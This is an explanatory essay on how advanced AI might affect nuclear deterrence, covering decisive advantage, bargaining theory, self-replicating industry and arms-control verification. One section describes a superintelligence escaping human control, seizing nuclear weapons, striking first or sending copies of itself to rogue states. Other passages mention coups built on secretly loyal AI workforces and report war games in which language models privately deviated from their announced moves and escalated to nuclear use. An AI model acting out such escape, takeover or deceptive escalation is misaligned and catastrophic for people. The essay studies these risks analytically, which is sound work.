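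Nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear response. If each of 20 demands had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one nuclear response would be about 18%. The later demands would probably be the riskiest, because they would threaten what the rival cares about most. Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, compares a nuclear crisis to an auction of risk, in which a government fighting for its survival can outbid a much stronger opponent.

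Persuasion might work without any threats. An AI far better than people at argument could design a separate campaign for every official in a rival government. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that this would be very effective against ordinary people, but much less so against leaders with their own AI advisers. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any message could make officials or soldiers act against their core interests. Successful persuasion would lower the danger, but an attempt that the rival discovered could raise it, because its leaders might dismiss a genuine reassurance in a later crisis as another trick.

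The leader could also outgrow its rival economically. The Soviet Union collapsed without losing a war to the United States, partly because of the cost of competing with a richer country. A country with factories that build more factories could apply far more economic pressure.

However, Russia kept most of the Soviet arsenal after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 1996 it had recovered the warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and it still has thousands. A collapsing state may also lose control of its weapons, and a government that sees collapse coming may take risks to prevent it. So outgrowing a rival could bring years of moderate danger followed by a short period of great danger.

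Buying out a rival is probably the safest method while it is under way. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes how *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pairs "robust military superiority" with an offer to share the benefits of AI widely. The offer would be easy to fund. China produces about 17% of world output, so if AI made the world economy ten times larger, doubling China's present income would take less than 2% of the total.

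But once a country had disarmed, it couldn't make the leader keep paying. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. A share of power, such as a veto over military uses of the leader's AI, would be a better guarantee than money, but a leader that granted a real veto would no longer be fully dominant.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, even after winning the race to AGI, because China could keep improving its deterrent with its own AI. The paper argues that Russia's economy and conventional forces, by contrast, would become obsolete, leaving the country vulnerable to political collapse and with little influence beyond its nuclear weapons.

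The essay considers the other nuclear states much easier to disarm, because they have fewer warheads and most depend more on other countries, as North Korea depends on China for food. But these states vary widely. Britain and France each keep a missile submarine at sea at all times, and as American allies they might accept protection without coercion. If the conclusion about China is right, the second premise would fail for the most important rival, and the world would have at least two AI powers.

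### The American monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The second premise was already true because no rival had weapons to remove. The United States only had to stop other countries from building them, but it failed to do so.

American leaders first tried diplomacy. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto in a body where America's friends could outvote it. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland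 abstaining, but it never took effect.

Some Americans preferred force. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the option of building up the arsenal, threatening the Soviet Union and attacking if necessary. Pimpale notes that supporters of preventive war included senior officers, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, quotes a line usually credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" He probably said it around 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended.

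One reason the United States didn't attack while it alone had atomic bombs was that it had so few. It had about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, probably too few to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The monopoly didn't even stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

The other reason was that the United States was unwilling to kill millions of people in a war that nobody could call self-defence. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Eisenhower apparently said this in 1957, when Soviet bombers could already reach American cities, so it is weaker evidence of that unwillingness than it looks. Still, by Pimpale's definition the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, because it lacked the will to use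 its lead and, for most of the period, probably the ability too.

A country with a large lead in AI might have more of both. Atomic bombs could destroy Moscow but couldn't search for a secret weapons laboratory or guard a uranium mine, and AI could help with both. If Shulman is right that the leader might disarm a rival with hardly any deaths, Eisenhower's objection would be much weaker. But the leader's task would be much harder than Truman's in one way, because its rivals would already have nuclear weapons.

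### Does better technology bring control?

Weisiger doubts that a country with a reliable nuclear monopoly would get its way in everyday disputes, let alone rule the world. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons but still defeated the United States, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021 after 20 years of war against far better-equipped American forces. Weisiger argues that more military strength would not have helped the United States impose its preferred government on Afghanistan or Iraq. He expects AI propaganda to make occupation harder, because people who suspect that a message comes from the occupier's machines may resist more fiercely.

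Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. America's much larger arsenal has not given the United States any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop building more weapons.

Disarming a country requires much less than governing it, so Vietnam and Afghanistan are weaker evidence against the optimistic argument than they first appear. UN inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s while Saddam Hussein remained in power. A dominant country could leave its rivals' politics alone and monitor only their uranium, plutonium and missiles. North Korea is a harder case because a country that already has nuclear weapons can use them to resist disarmament.

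The usual reply is that superintelligence may differ in kind from earlier military technology. Americans grew tired of the Vietnam War because their soldiers were dying, but robots could occupy a country indefinitely without such deaths. Rendall and colleagues think people may be no better at guessing whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent than gorillas would be at guessing how humans could defeat them.

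Fearon answers that if AI can do anything physics permits, we can't usefully discuss policy. He thinks it makes more sense to begin with what a superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues respond that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to be unsure whether deterrence would survive, but no reason to be confident that it would fail.

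### What could still go wrong

A dominant power could never be quite sure it had found every bomb. South Africa secretly built six and revealed them only in 1993, after taking them apart. Fearon mentions the oceans and remote orbits as places to hide weapons. Modern warheads lose power unless someone replaces their tritium, half of which decays every 12 years or so, but simpler bombs without tritium can last for decades. A group with one hidden bomb could destroy a city, though it could hardly start a war on the scale that two large arsenals make possible.

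The dominant power's own arsenal is probably a bigger worry. In a civil war, each side might capture part of it. The government could destroy its nuclear weapons once its rivals had none, but might keep some in case a hidden bomb turned up.

Plotters might also try to seize power. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that officials, officers or the heads of AI projects could build an AI workforce loyal only to them. A coup today needs many soldiers to obey orders, and some may refuse. Automated forces with secret loyalties would remove that safeguard. A coup that succeeded quickly would leave all the weapons with one owner, but one that only partly succeeded could create two armed sides.

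Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. Without them, a singleton could decay as empires have, losing its technical lead or splitting along regional lines.

Suppose a singleton, meaning a single dominant AI power, has a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year, so that it lasts 200 years on average, and that one breakdown in ten leads to a major nuclear war. The annual risk of such a war would be 0.05%, about a fifth of the 0.24% implied by the median expert's estimate for today. If creating the singleton carried a 5% chance of major nuclear war, the lower annual risk would take about 26 years to offset it. If that chance were 20%, offsetting it would take about 105 years, and four in ten singletons would have broken down by then. A peaceful route to dominance could therefore reduce the total danger even if the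 singleton were fairly short-lived, but after a violent route the peace would have to last much longer.

### If the dominant power is an AI

Rendall and colleagues point out that the dominant power might be a superintelligence that had escaped human control. It could end the danger of nuclear war between countries by taking over or disabling their weapons. All four premises could then be true even if the outcome was catastrophic for people.

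Nuclear weapons might play a part in the struggle for control. People could stop a hostile AI only before it became too powerful, and the AI might expect them to try. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Rendall and colleagues also mention that an AI could send copies of itself to governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A weak nuclear state that accepted could quickly become much more dangerous.

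Nuclear threats might also work less well against an AI than against a government. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that wars between people often stay limited because both sides have cities, civilians and borders, and each can spare the other's. AIs may have none of these. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* commented that an AI could restore itself from backups, so it might accept losing 99% of its own side if that wiped out the enemy.

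An AI would need electricity, chips and repairs. Until it had robots that could supply them, it would depend on people and factories that a nuclear war could destroy. Deterrence should therefore work better against an AI at that stage than against one with its own automated industry.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs roughly as powerful as people. A far stronger AI would not need to bargain with people. If it could win with few losses by other means, it would also have little reason to fight a nuclear war, which would destroy resources it might want.

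### Lasting tyranny

Even if people stayed in charge, critics worry about who they would be. Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control everyone in it, and concludes that democracies must get there first. Fearon doubts that any system of accountability could make it safe to trust even one's own government with godlike powers.

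Bostrom points out that when a single country goes bad today, the damage is limited because its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better places. None of this would help under a bad world government, because there would be nowhere outside it. Relying on a singleton to prevent nuclear war for centuries also means relying on nobody being able to remove it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but any society strong enough to restrain the central power might also be able to fight it.

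## Would several AI powers deter one another or fight?

If nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, several countries will have advanced AI, probably including the United States and China. Strategists call this a multipolar outcome. Each country could use AI to protect its own nuclear weapons and to look for its rivals'. The Cold War showed that hostile nuclear powers can go decades without an all-out war, but AI might remove some of the reasons they avoided one.

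### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" examines why governments sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 1 unit to each of them. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage worth a to A and b to B. A prefers peace if its share of the prize is larger than p − a, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than p + b. If p is 0.5 and war would do 0.2 units of damage to each side, any deal that gave A between 0.3 and 0.7 would be better for both than war. The width of this range is a + b, so more destructive wars leave more room for agreement.

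Fearon found three reasons why rational governments might fight anyway:

- They may face a commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.
- They may have private information about their own strength or determination, and a reason to bluff about it.
- They may be unable to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thought this was rarely the main cause, because one side can usually compensate the other in some other way.

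To see how a commitment problem works, suppose B expects A's chance of winning a war to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to B, where 0.2 is the damage B would suffer from war. Next year A could get 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will insist on at least that much, leaving B with 0.3 at best and perhaps nothing. B may therefore choose to fight now, although both would do better if B could trust A to give it more than 0.3 next year.

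Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If war would do B damage equal to five times the value of the prize, fighting now would be worth −4.5, and B would rather give up the whole prize. So a shift in ordinary military or economic power is a poor reason for war. The exceptions are shifts that threaten B's survival, which B may value far more than any ordinary prize, and shifts that would soon take away B's ability to retaliate.

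An advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem, because neither side can trust the other to wait. Let f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and s its chance if B does. A deal that both sides prefer to attacking exists only if f − s is less than a + b, the total harm war would do to the two sides. If a and b are each 0.2, no such deal exists when striking first raises A's chance from 0.25 to 0.75, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. If a and b are each 5, a deal always exists, because f − s can never be more than 1. AI could therefore cause a war by making surprise attacks more effective or by making retaliation less harmful.

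Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's causes of war to the years of rapid AI progress, and some of them should fade afterward. The fear of being overtaken is strongest when one country is improving much faster than another, so it should weaken if all the AI powers grow at similar rates. But technology may never stabilize completely. Bracken expects no advantage to last long, because rivals will copy it or find something better. Each period of vulnerability would then be shorter, but there could be many of them.

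Secrets are likely to last longer. Cotton-Barratt points out that a country with a new weapon may be unable to demonstrate it without helping its rivals counter it. Discoveries may become rarer after the transition, but much of a country's strength will still be in its software. Rivals could count its drones by satellite without learning that an update had made them twice as effective.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks AI could create new disputes over things that countries can't divide. One example might be control of an AI system that would set the rules for everyone else. He adds that many people value power for its own sake, so a share of the wealth from AI might not satisfy them. Leaders may also misunderstand new technology or let national pride affect their decisions.

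| Cause of war | While AI is advancing fast | If technology settles |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being overtaken | Strong | Weak if rivals grow at similar rates |
| Advantage of striking first | Depends on the weapons | Lasts as long as the weapons do |
| Secret capabilities | Strong | Weaker, but software remains hard to observe |
| Indivisible stakes | New disputes may appear | Last until someone settles them |
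| Misunderstanding of new weapons | Strong | Weaker as leaders gain experience |

### Weapons that multiply

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, argued that countries with self-copying factories could not keep a stable peace by threatening each other. His main example was the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that could build almost anything from individual molecules, including copies of itself. If an assembler could copy itself in 15 minutes, a country might turn all its available raw materials into weapons in as little as a day.

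Gubrud's argument has four steps:

1. Production grows exponentially, so a country that starts one doubling late has half as many weapons as its rival.
2. An advantage of only a few to one might make a surprise attack succeed. Each side therefore wants to start building first, and dares not wait once it suspects that the other has started.
3. The build-up slows only when materials and energy run short. Both sides then have enormous forces, and they compete for the oceans and space, which nobody owns.
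4. Their forces mingle there, with enemies close together. A side that attacks everywhere at once can destroy many of the other's weapons before they respond.

The danger is greatest between rivals of roughly equal strength. A country facing a much stronger one may give way, but equals are more likely to respond to a threat with one of their own. Small differences between them also add to the danger. A country with slightly worse technology might start building early and in secret, because that could be its only chance to lead. A country that had long been stronger might attack when it saw a rival catching up.

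Crowding makes a surprise attack more dangerous. If the number of machines in a given volume rises a thousandfold, the average distance between neighbours falls to about a tenth. In orbit, a laser beam would cross 10 kilometres in about 33 microseconds, although it would need longer to damage its target. A radio warning would take roughly 70 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, about 2,000 times as long as the beam's journey. An attacker that had sent its orders in advance could therefore begin firing everywhere before the defender's distant satellites received a warning.

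Gubrud thought that swarms of tiny sensors would also leave missile submarines unable to hide in any waters where a navy couldn't keep the sensors out. Self-copying factories might easily build the thousands of underwater drones needed for the search described earlier. Automated tunnelling machines could build shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days. Finding the enemy's submarines and sheltering the population would both reduce the harm an attacker expects from retaliation, and so make a first strike more attractive.

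Countries could respond by building more nuclear weapons. Gubrud estimated that China or India could have tens of thousands of warheads after about a decade using only ordinary technology, and that molecular factories could raise a country's total into the millions. He accepted that such arsenals ought to deter any attack, but doubted that leaders would stay calm with so many weapons so close together.

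Gubrud also thought advanced AI could create much the same problem without molecular assemblers, because an industry that needs no human workers can copy itself, as Shulman also argues. Gubrud noted that ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than assemblers would, but gave no figures.

### What if the factories are slower?

The pressure to start first depends on how far behind a late start leaves a side, which depends on how quickly production doubles. The table assumes both sides' production grows at the same rate once it starts.

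| Doubling time | Advantage from starting a month earlier | Head start needed for a four-to-one advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Limited only by materials and energy | 30 minutes |
| 1 month | 2 to 1 | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1.26 to 1 | 6 months |
| 1 year | 1.06 to 1 | 2 years |

Even Shulman, whose forecast of industrial growth is unusually fast, expects industry to take a few months to double at first. If it doubled every three months, a country that started a month late would have about 20% fewer weapons than its rival, probably too small an advantage for the rival to risk nuclear war. A country would have to start six months late to fall behind by four to one, and it would probably notice so much new construction well before then.

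Existing weapons reduce the advantage further. Suppose two countries have equal forces and each adds 1% every month. One then starts doubling its output every three months, and the other does the same a month later. After a year, the first country has only about 9% more weapons than the second.

So the first half of Gubrud's argument is weak unless something like molecular assemblers arrives. A slow political system could still be a problem, since a government that spent six months debating its budget could lose two doublings.

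The second half, about mingled forces, depends much less on speed. Two satellite fleets that share the same orbits are equally exposed to a surprise attack whether they took ten years or a day to fill them. Some of those satellites would carry warnings of missile launches and orders to nuclear forces, so a battle in space could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

A country that won a battle in space or at sea would still face its enemy's missiles in tunnels and submarines in well-guarded home waters. Gubrud imagines a commander who expects the fighting to stay in places nobody owns, because neither side would dare attack the other's homeland. Nuclear war seems more likely to start through escalation from a limited battle like this than through a planned all-out attack.

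### A nuclear state left behind

Some nuclear states may not have advanced AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia won't have it unless another country helps. Russia would then be left relying on nuclear weapons, a "binary and unreliable" source of influence.

A country with valuable exports and a strong army can respond to minor harm with a minor penalty, but a country that has only nuclear weapons has to either give way or threaten a catastrophe. It would probably make nuclear threats in more disputes, and its rivals would have good reason to doubt most of them. If it made one serious threat a year and one in 200 led to war, the threats would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual risk, about double the median expert's estimate for a large nuclear war today.

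This country would also face the most lasting form of Fearon's commitment problem, because without its own AI industry it could not hope to catch up and would expect to grow relatively weaker every year. Gubrud suggests it might one day discover insect-sized machines near its missiles. States usually tolerate spying in peacetime, but these machines could be the last warning before a disarming attack, and leaders who found them might feel they had to use their weapons or lose them.

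Being left behind is still a poor reason to start a nuclear war, since retaliation would destroy the attacker immediately, while its decline would be slow. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then broke apart in 1991 without using nuclear weapons. This is encouraging, but Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States was about to disarm them.

The AI powers could also make it easier for a weaker country to accept its decline. They could share the wealth from AI, as described earlier, or sell the country enough AI to protect its command systems and hide its missiles. China might do this for Russia to keep an ally. The help could make both sides safer if it went mainly to defence.

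Other nuclear states might share Russia's position. If the United States and China were the only countries with advanced AI of their own, the other seven nuclear states would depend on another country for it. Britain and France would have a friendly supplier in the United States. Pakistan and North Korea would probably turn to China, which might refuse or demand a lot in return.

### Would automated countries fear retaliation less?

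A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI with backups might fear retaliation much less than people do.

A reply in the same discussion extended this idea to governments. Anyone who recovers quickly, takes risks easily or cares mainly about the distant future will find an attack worthwhile with only a small military lead. A government that cares about its citizens must be confident of winning with almost no losses before it attacks. But once machines do all the work, a government no longer needs its citizens' labor and may become more willing to endanger them.

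According to the reply, few leaders would be likely to start a nuclear war on purpose for this reason. The reply treated brinkmanship, in which leaders take bigger risks to win ordinary disputes, as the greater concern. Its example was an accidental war over an American demand for a larger share of the Moon's surface.

Under Fearon's inequality, whether a first-strike advantage can rule out a deal depends on how much leaders expect to lose in a nuclear war. If they think each side would lose five times the value of what they are fighting over, no advantage is large enough. If they expect each side to lose only a tenth of that value, an advantage of 20 percentage points in the chance of winning would be enough.

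Backups can't run without chips and electricity, so even an automated country would have reason to fear retaliation until its industry was widely dispersed. A rival could also target the leaders themselves or anything else they still cared about.

Some leaders have said they could accept enormous losses. Mao Zedong told a meeting in Moscow in 1957 that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, however, he kept the country's arsenal small and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Mao acted much more cautiously than he spoke, but he needed his people as farmers and soldiers, and the ruler of an automated country might not.

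### How AI models behave in nuclear crises

Leaders might also ask AI what to do in a crisis, or let it decide. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behave when they play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

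On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model.

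Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a leader only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so a single case changes a model's percentage by about 7 points. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action.

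Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

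Payne reports a game in which two copies of Claude quickly fought a nuclear war, although each found the other's threats believable. He sees this as a challenge to the idea that believable threats keep the peace. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other believable, and their game lasted 40 turns. One game per pairing is too few to support a general conclusion.

The results are better evidence about the models than about real crises. The game gave the models personalities and told them that important interests were at stake, every game produced a winner, and the models had no families or cities to lose. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. That suggests the models' choices are a poor guide to what human leaders would do, and that leaders should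 be careful about taking the models' advice. AI companies have since released much more capable models, which may behave differently.

Leo Keay also doubts that the King's College games reveal much about real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, he describes his own simulations, including a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and ran each kind of scenario hundreds of times.

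In his simulations, leaders usually turned to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their country was in danger of collapse. They mostly used the weapons in limited numbers against military targets. The most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage, and decisive victories were rare.

Keay says his exercises with human players led to similar conclusions, but he had already used lessons from human exercises to design the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. His results are still a useful warning that a nuclear power with plenty of survivable weapons might use a few of them to avoid losing a conventional war.

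### Would leaders let AI decide?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. American law calls for keeping a person involved in such decisions, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.

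Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is paying much more attention to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work than for nuclear operations. But it is also working on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack.

These are good reasons to expect people to keep control for now, but they will be weaker if leaders have relied on AI for years in almost everything else. A president who kept sole authority to launch might still depend on AI to assess what was happening, what the enemy intended and which options were available.

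Faster weapons would increase that dependence. AI Frontiers says that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Missiles from submarines near the coast can already arrive that quickly, but hypersonic missiles would let a country create the same time pressure from much farther away.

An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how AI can influence a military decision that people still make. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

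According to CNN's findings, as summarized in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI to turn the results into a report. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

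American forces prepared to stop a ship because of AI-generated information, and armed personnel were getting ready to board while aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. A closer check exposed the mistake before the operation began. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not learn what the ship was really carrying.

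Three senators asked for an investigation, but the material they released did not independently confirm what had happened, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

An analyst trusted a chatbot's mistake, and other people began to act on it. The danger did not require anyone to give AI control of a weapon. In the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that goes far beyond the known facts. The claim that the report "almost started a war" came from one of CNN's sources, and boarding a cargo ship would have been several steps away from a nuclear exchange.

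With more accurate AI, a smaller share of reports would contain such mistakes, but there might be many more reports. If AI let analysts write 100 times as many reports and cut the error rate to a tenth, the number of false reports would still rise tenfold. Much would depend on whether the people checking the reports could keep up.

### How AI could make deterrence safer

AI could also help leaders recognise false alarms. Suppose a country's warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and a real attack happens once in a thousand years. Then about 1% of alarms are real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, about half of the remaining alarms would be real.

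Making false alarms rarer might reduce the danger by less than it seems, because leaders would take each alarm more seriously. Suppose their chance of launching after an alarm equals the chance that the alarm is real. If false alarms became a hundred times rarer, the annual risk of launching by mistake would only halve, from 0.1% to 0.05%. A country whose weapons could survive an attack would be much less likely to launch by mistake, because its leaders could wait to see whether anything exploded.

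AI could prevent other mistakes by instantly translating messages between military commanders and warning them when a planned exercise might look like an attack. Keay suggests that AI could also explore millions of ways a crisis might develop, while human planners can study only a handful. Leaders might then discover in peacetime that a step they considered safe often led to disaster. They would still have to guard against a model that repeated its developers' assumptions.

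Secure nuclear forces on every side would be the most valuable change. Automated construction could lower the cost of the tunnels, decoys and buried cables described earlier, and several powers with similar AI could all build them. The swarms of sensors Gubrud describes might make the open ocean unsafe for submarines, but a country could still keep the sensors out of its tunnels and perhaps its coastal waters.

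Several powers can also coexist more easily if their security depends on having warheads that would survive an attack. Suppose three rivals have 1,000 warheads each. Each may fear that the other two will combine their 2,000 against it, but if it builds another 1,000, the others will feel less safe. If each had 200 warheads that nobody could find, none would need to match the others' combined total.

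Having more powers still creates more chances for conflict. Two powers have one relationship to manage, three have three, and five have ten. A missile defence aimed at one country may also threaten another, as China's objections to American defences against North Korea show. An AI power that felt secure against every rival might be more willing to fight small wars, which could grow into larger ones.

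### The Cold War as a test

The years after the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, are the best historical example of what happens when a second power acquires a revolutionary weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union fought on opposite sides of the Korean War, and later came close to war over Berlin and Cuba. They avoided nuclear war, but that is weak evidence of how large the risk was. If the risk had been 2% a year for the 13 years to 1962, they would still have had a 77% chance of avoiding nuclear war.

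Gubrud attributes much of the danger of the early Cold War to the technology of the time. American plans in the 1950s relied on a massive first strike if war seemed certain, even after the Soviet Union could retaliate. Intercontinental missiles then made bombers vulnerable on the ground and left leaders only minutes of warning. He sees the Cuban Missile Crisis as the peak of a longer crisis caused by the change from bombers to missiles.

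Confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union became less frequent after 1962. Both countries put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and strategists came to accept mutual assured destruction. This supports the view that rivals can become safer once their nuclear forces can survive a first strike, even if they remain enemies and keep building weapons.

But secure forces can't explain all of the improvement. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, several years before the Soviet Union had a large fleet of modern missile submarines. The Cuban crisis seems to have frightened leaders into being more careful before the weapons became fully secure. The Berlin Wall, built in 1961, had also made one of their most dangerous disputes less urgent. If the same holds for AI powers, they may need some political agreement as well as better ways to protect their missiles.

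The 1969 conflict between China and the Soviet Union is a useful comparison because their forces were so unequal. China had tested its first nuclear weapon only five years earlier and could not be sure of retaliating. After deadly fighting on the border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked them, perhaps partly because its leaders could not predict how China or the United States would respond. China's weak deterrent was at least compatible with peace, though it invited Soviet threats for several months.

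The danger returned in 1983, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads that could survive an attack. In September, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

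New technology was again part of the problem. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders believed these could reach their command centres within minutes. Soviet submarines could have retaliated even if the silos had been destroyed, but this was less reassuring to leaders who might be killed before they could give the order. By then, the two countries had 34 years of experience in managing their nuclear rivalry.

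## Could AI make nuclear arms control or disarmament work?

The Cold War rivals also used treaties to make their competition safer. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, partly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow. But those agreements never covered every warhead, and the last of them has expired. If AI let governments check that a rival had given up its weapons, they might cut their arsenals much further, and the risk of nuclear war could fall without one country dominating the rest.

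### Why deep cuts are hard

Nuclear arms treaties have mostly counted things that are too big to hide. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* (Yan and Glaser) explains that inspectors count warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them. New START, for example, counted every bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. New START inspectors also could not enter the sites where each side stored its spare warheads, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). The treaty left out Russia's 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range weapons.

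These gaps matter little while arsenals are large. If two rivals each declare 4,000 warheads and one secretly keeps 20 more, its arsenal is 0.5% larger than declared, which makes no military difference. If each declares 50, the same 20 warheads make the cheat's arsenal 40% larger than declared. The table assumes that every declared warhead sits in its own silo, that destroying a silo takes two warheads, and that the attacker fires everything it has.

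| Warheads declared by each side | Extra from 20 hidden warheads | Victim's warheads left after an attack without the hidden 20 | Left after an attack with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 1,990 |
| 200 | 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 50 | 40% | 25 | 15 |

If both sides had promised to disarm completely, the cheat would have a nuclear monopoly.

Twenty warheads are also hard to find. Suppose the cheat puts them all in one of 1,000 suitable buildings, and inspectors can visit 50 buildings a year. The inspectors would have a 5% chance of finding them each year. If AI could use satellite images and shipping records to narrow the list to 100 buildings, including the right one, the chance would rise to 50%.

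More inspections would help too, but inspectors may learn things that would be useful in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind. Leaving out some details, their model says that a country will keep to a deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret build-up succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheating side loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from a successful build-up, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is zero, the other side needs a 33% chance of detecting the build-up to deter cheating when G is 40, and a 78% chance when G is 80. Hidden warheads are worth more when the rival has few, so monitoring has to improve as arsenals shrink. Coe and Vaynman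 point out that holding a country to 100 weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none.

A country will also refuse inspections that would reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if the least inspection needed to deter cheating is still safe for the inspected country.

Iraq shows what can happen when weapons inspections threaten to expose a government's other secrets. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam himself, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

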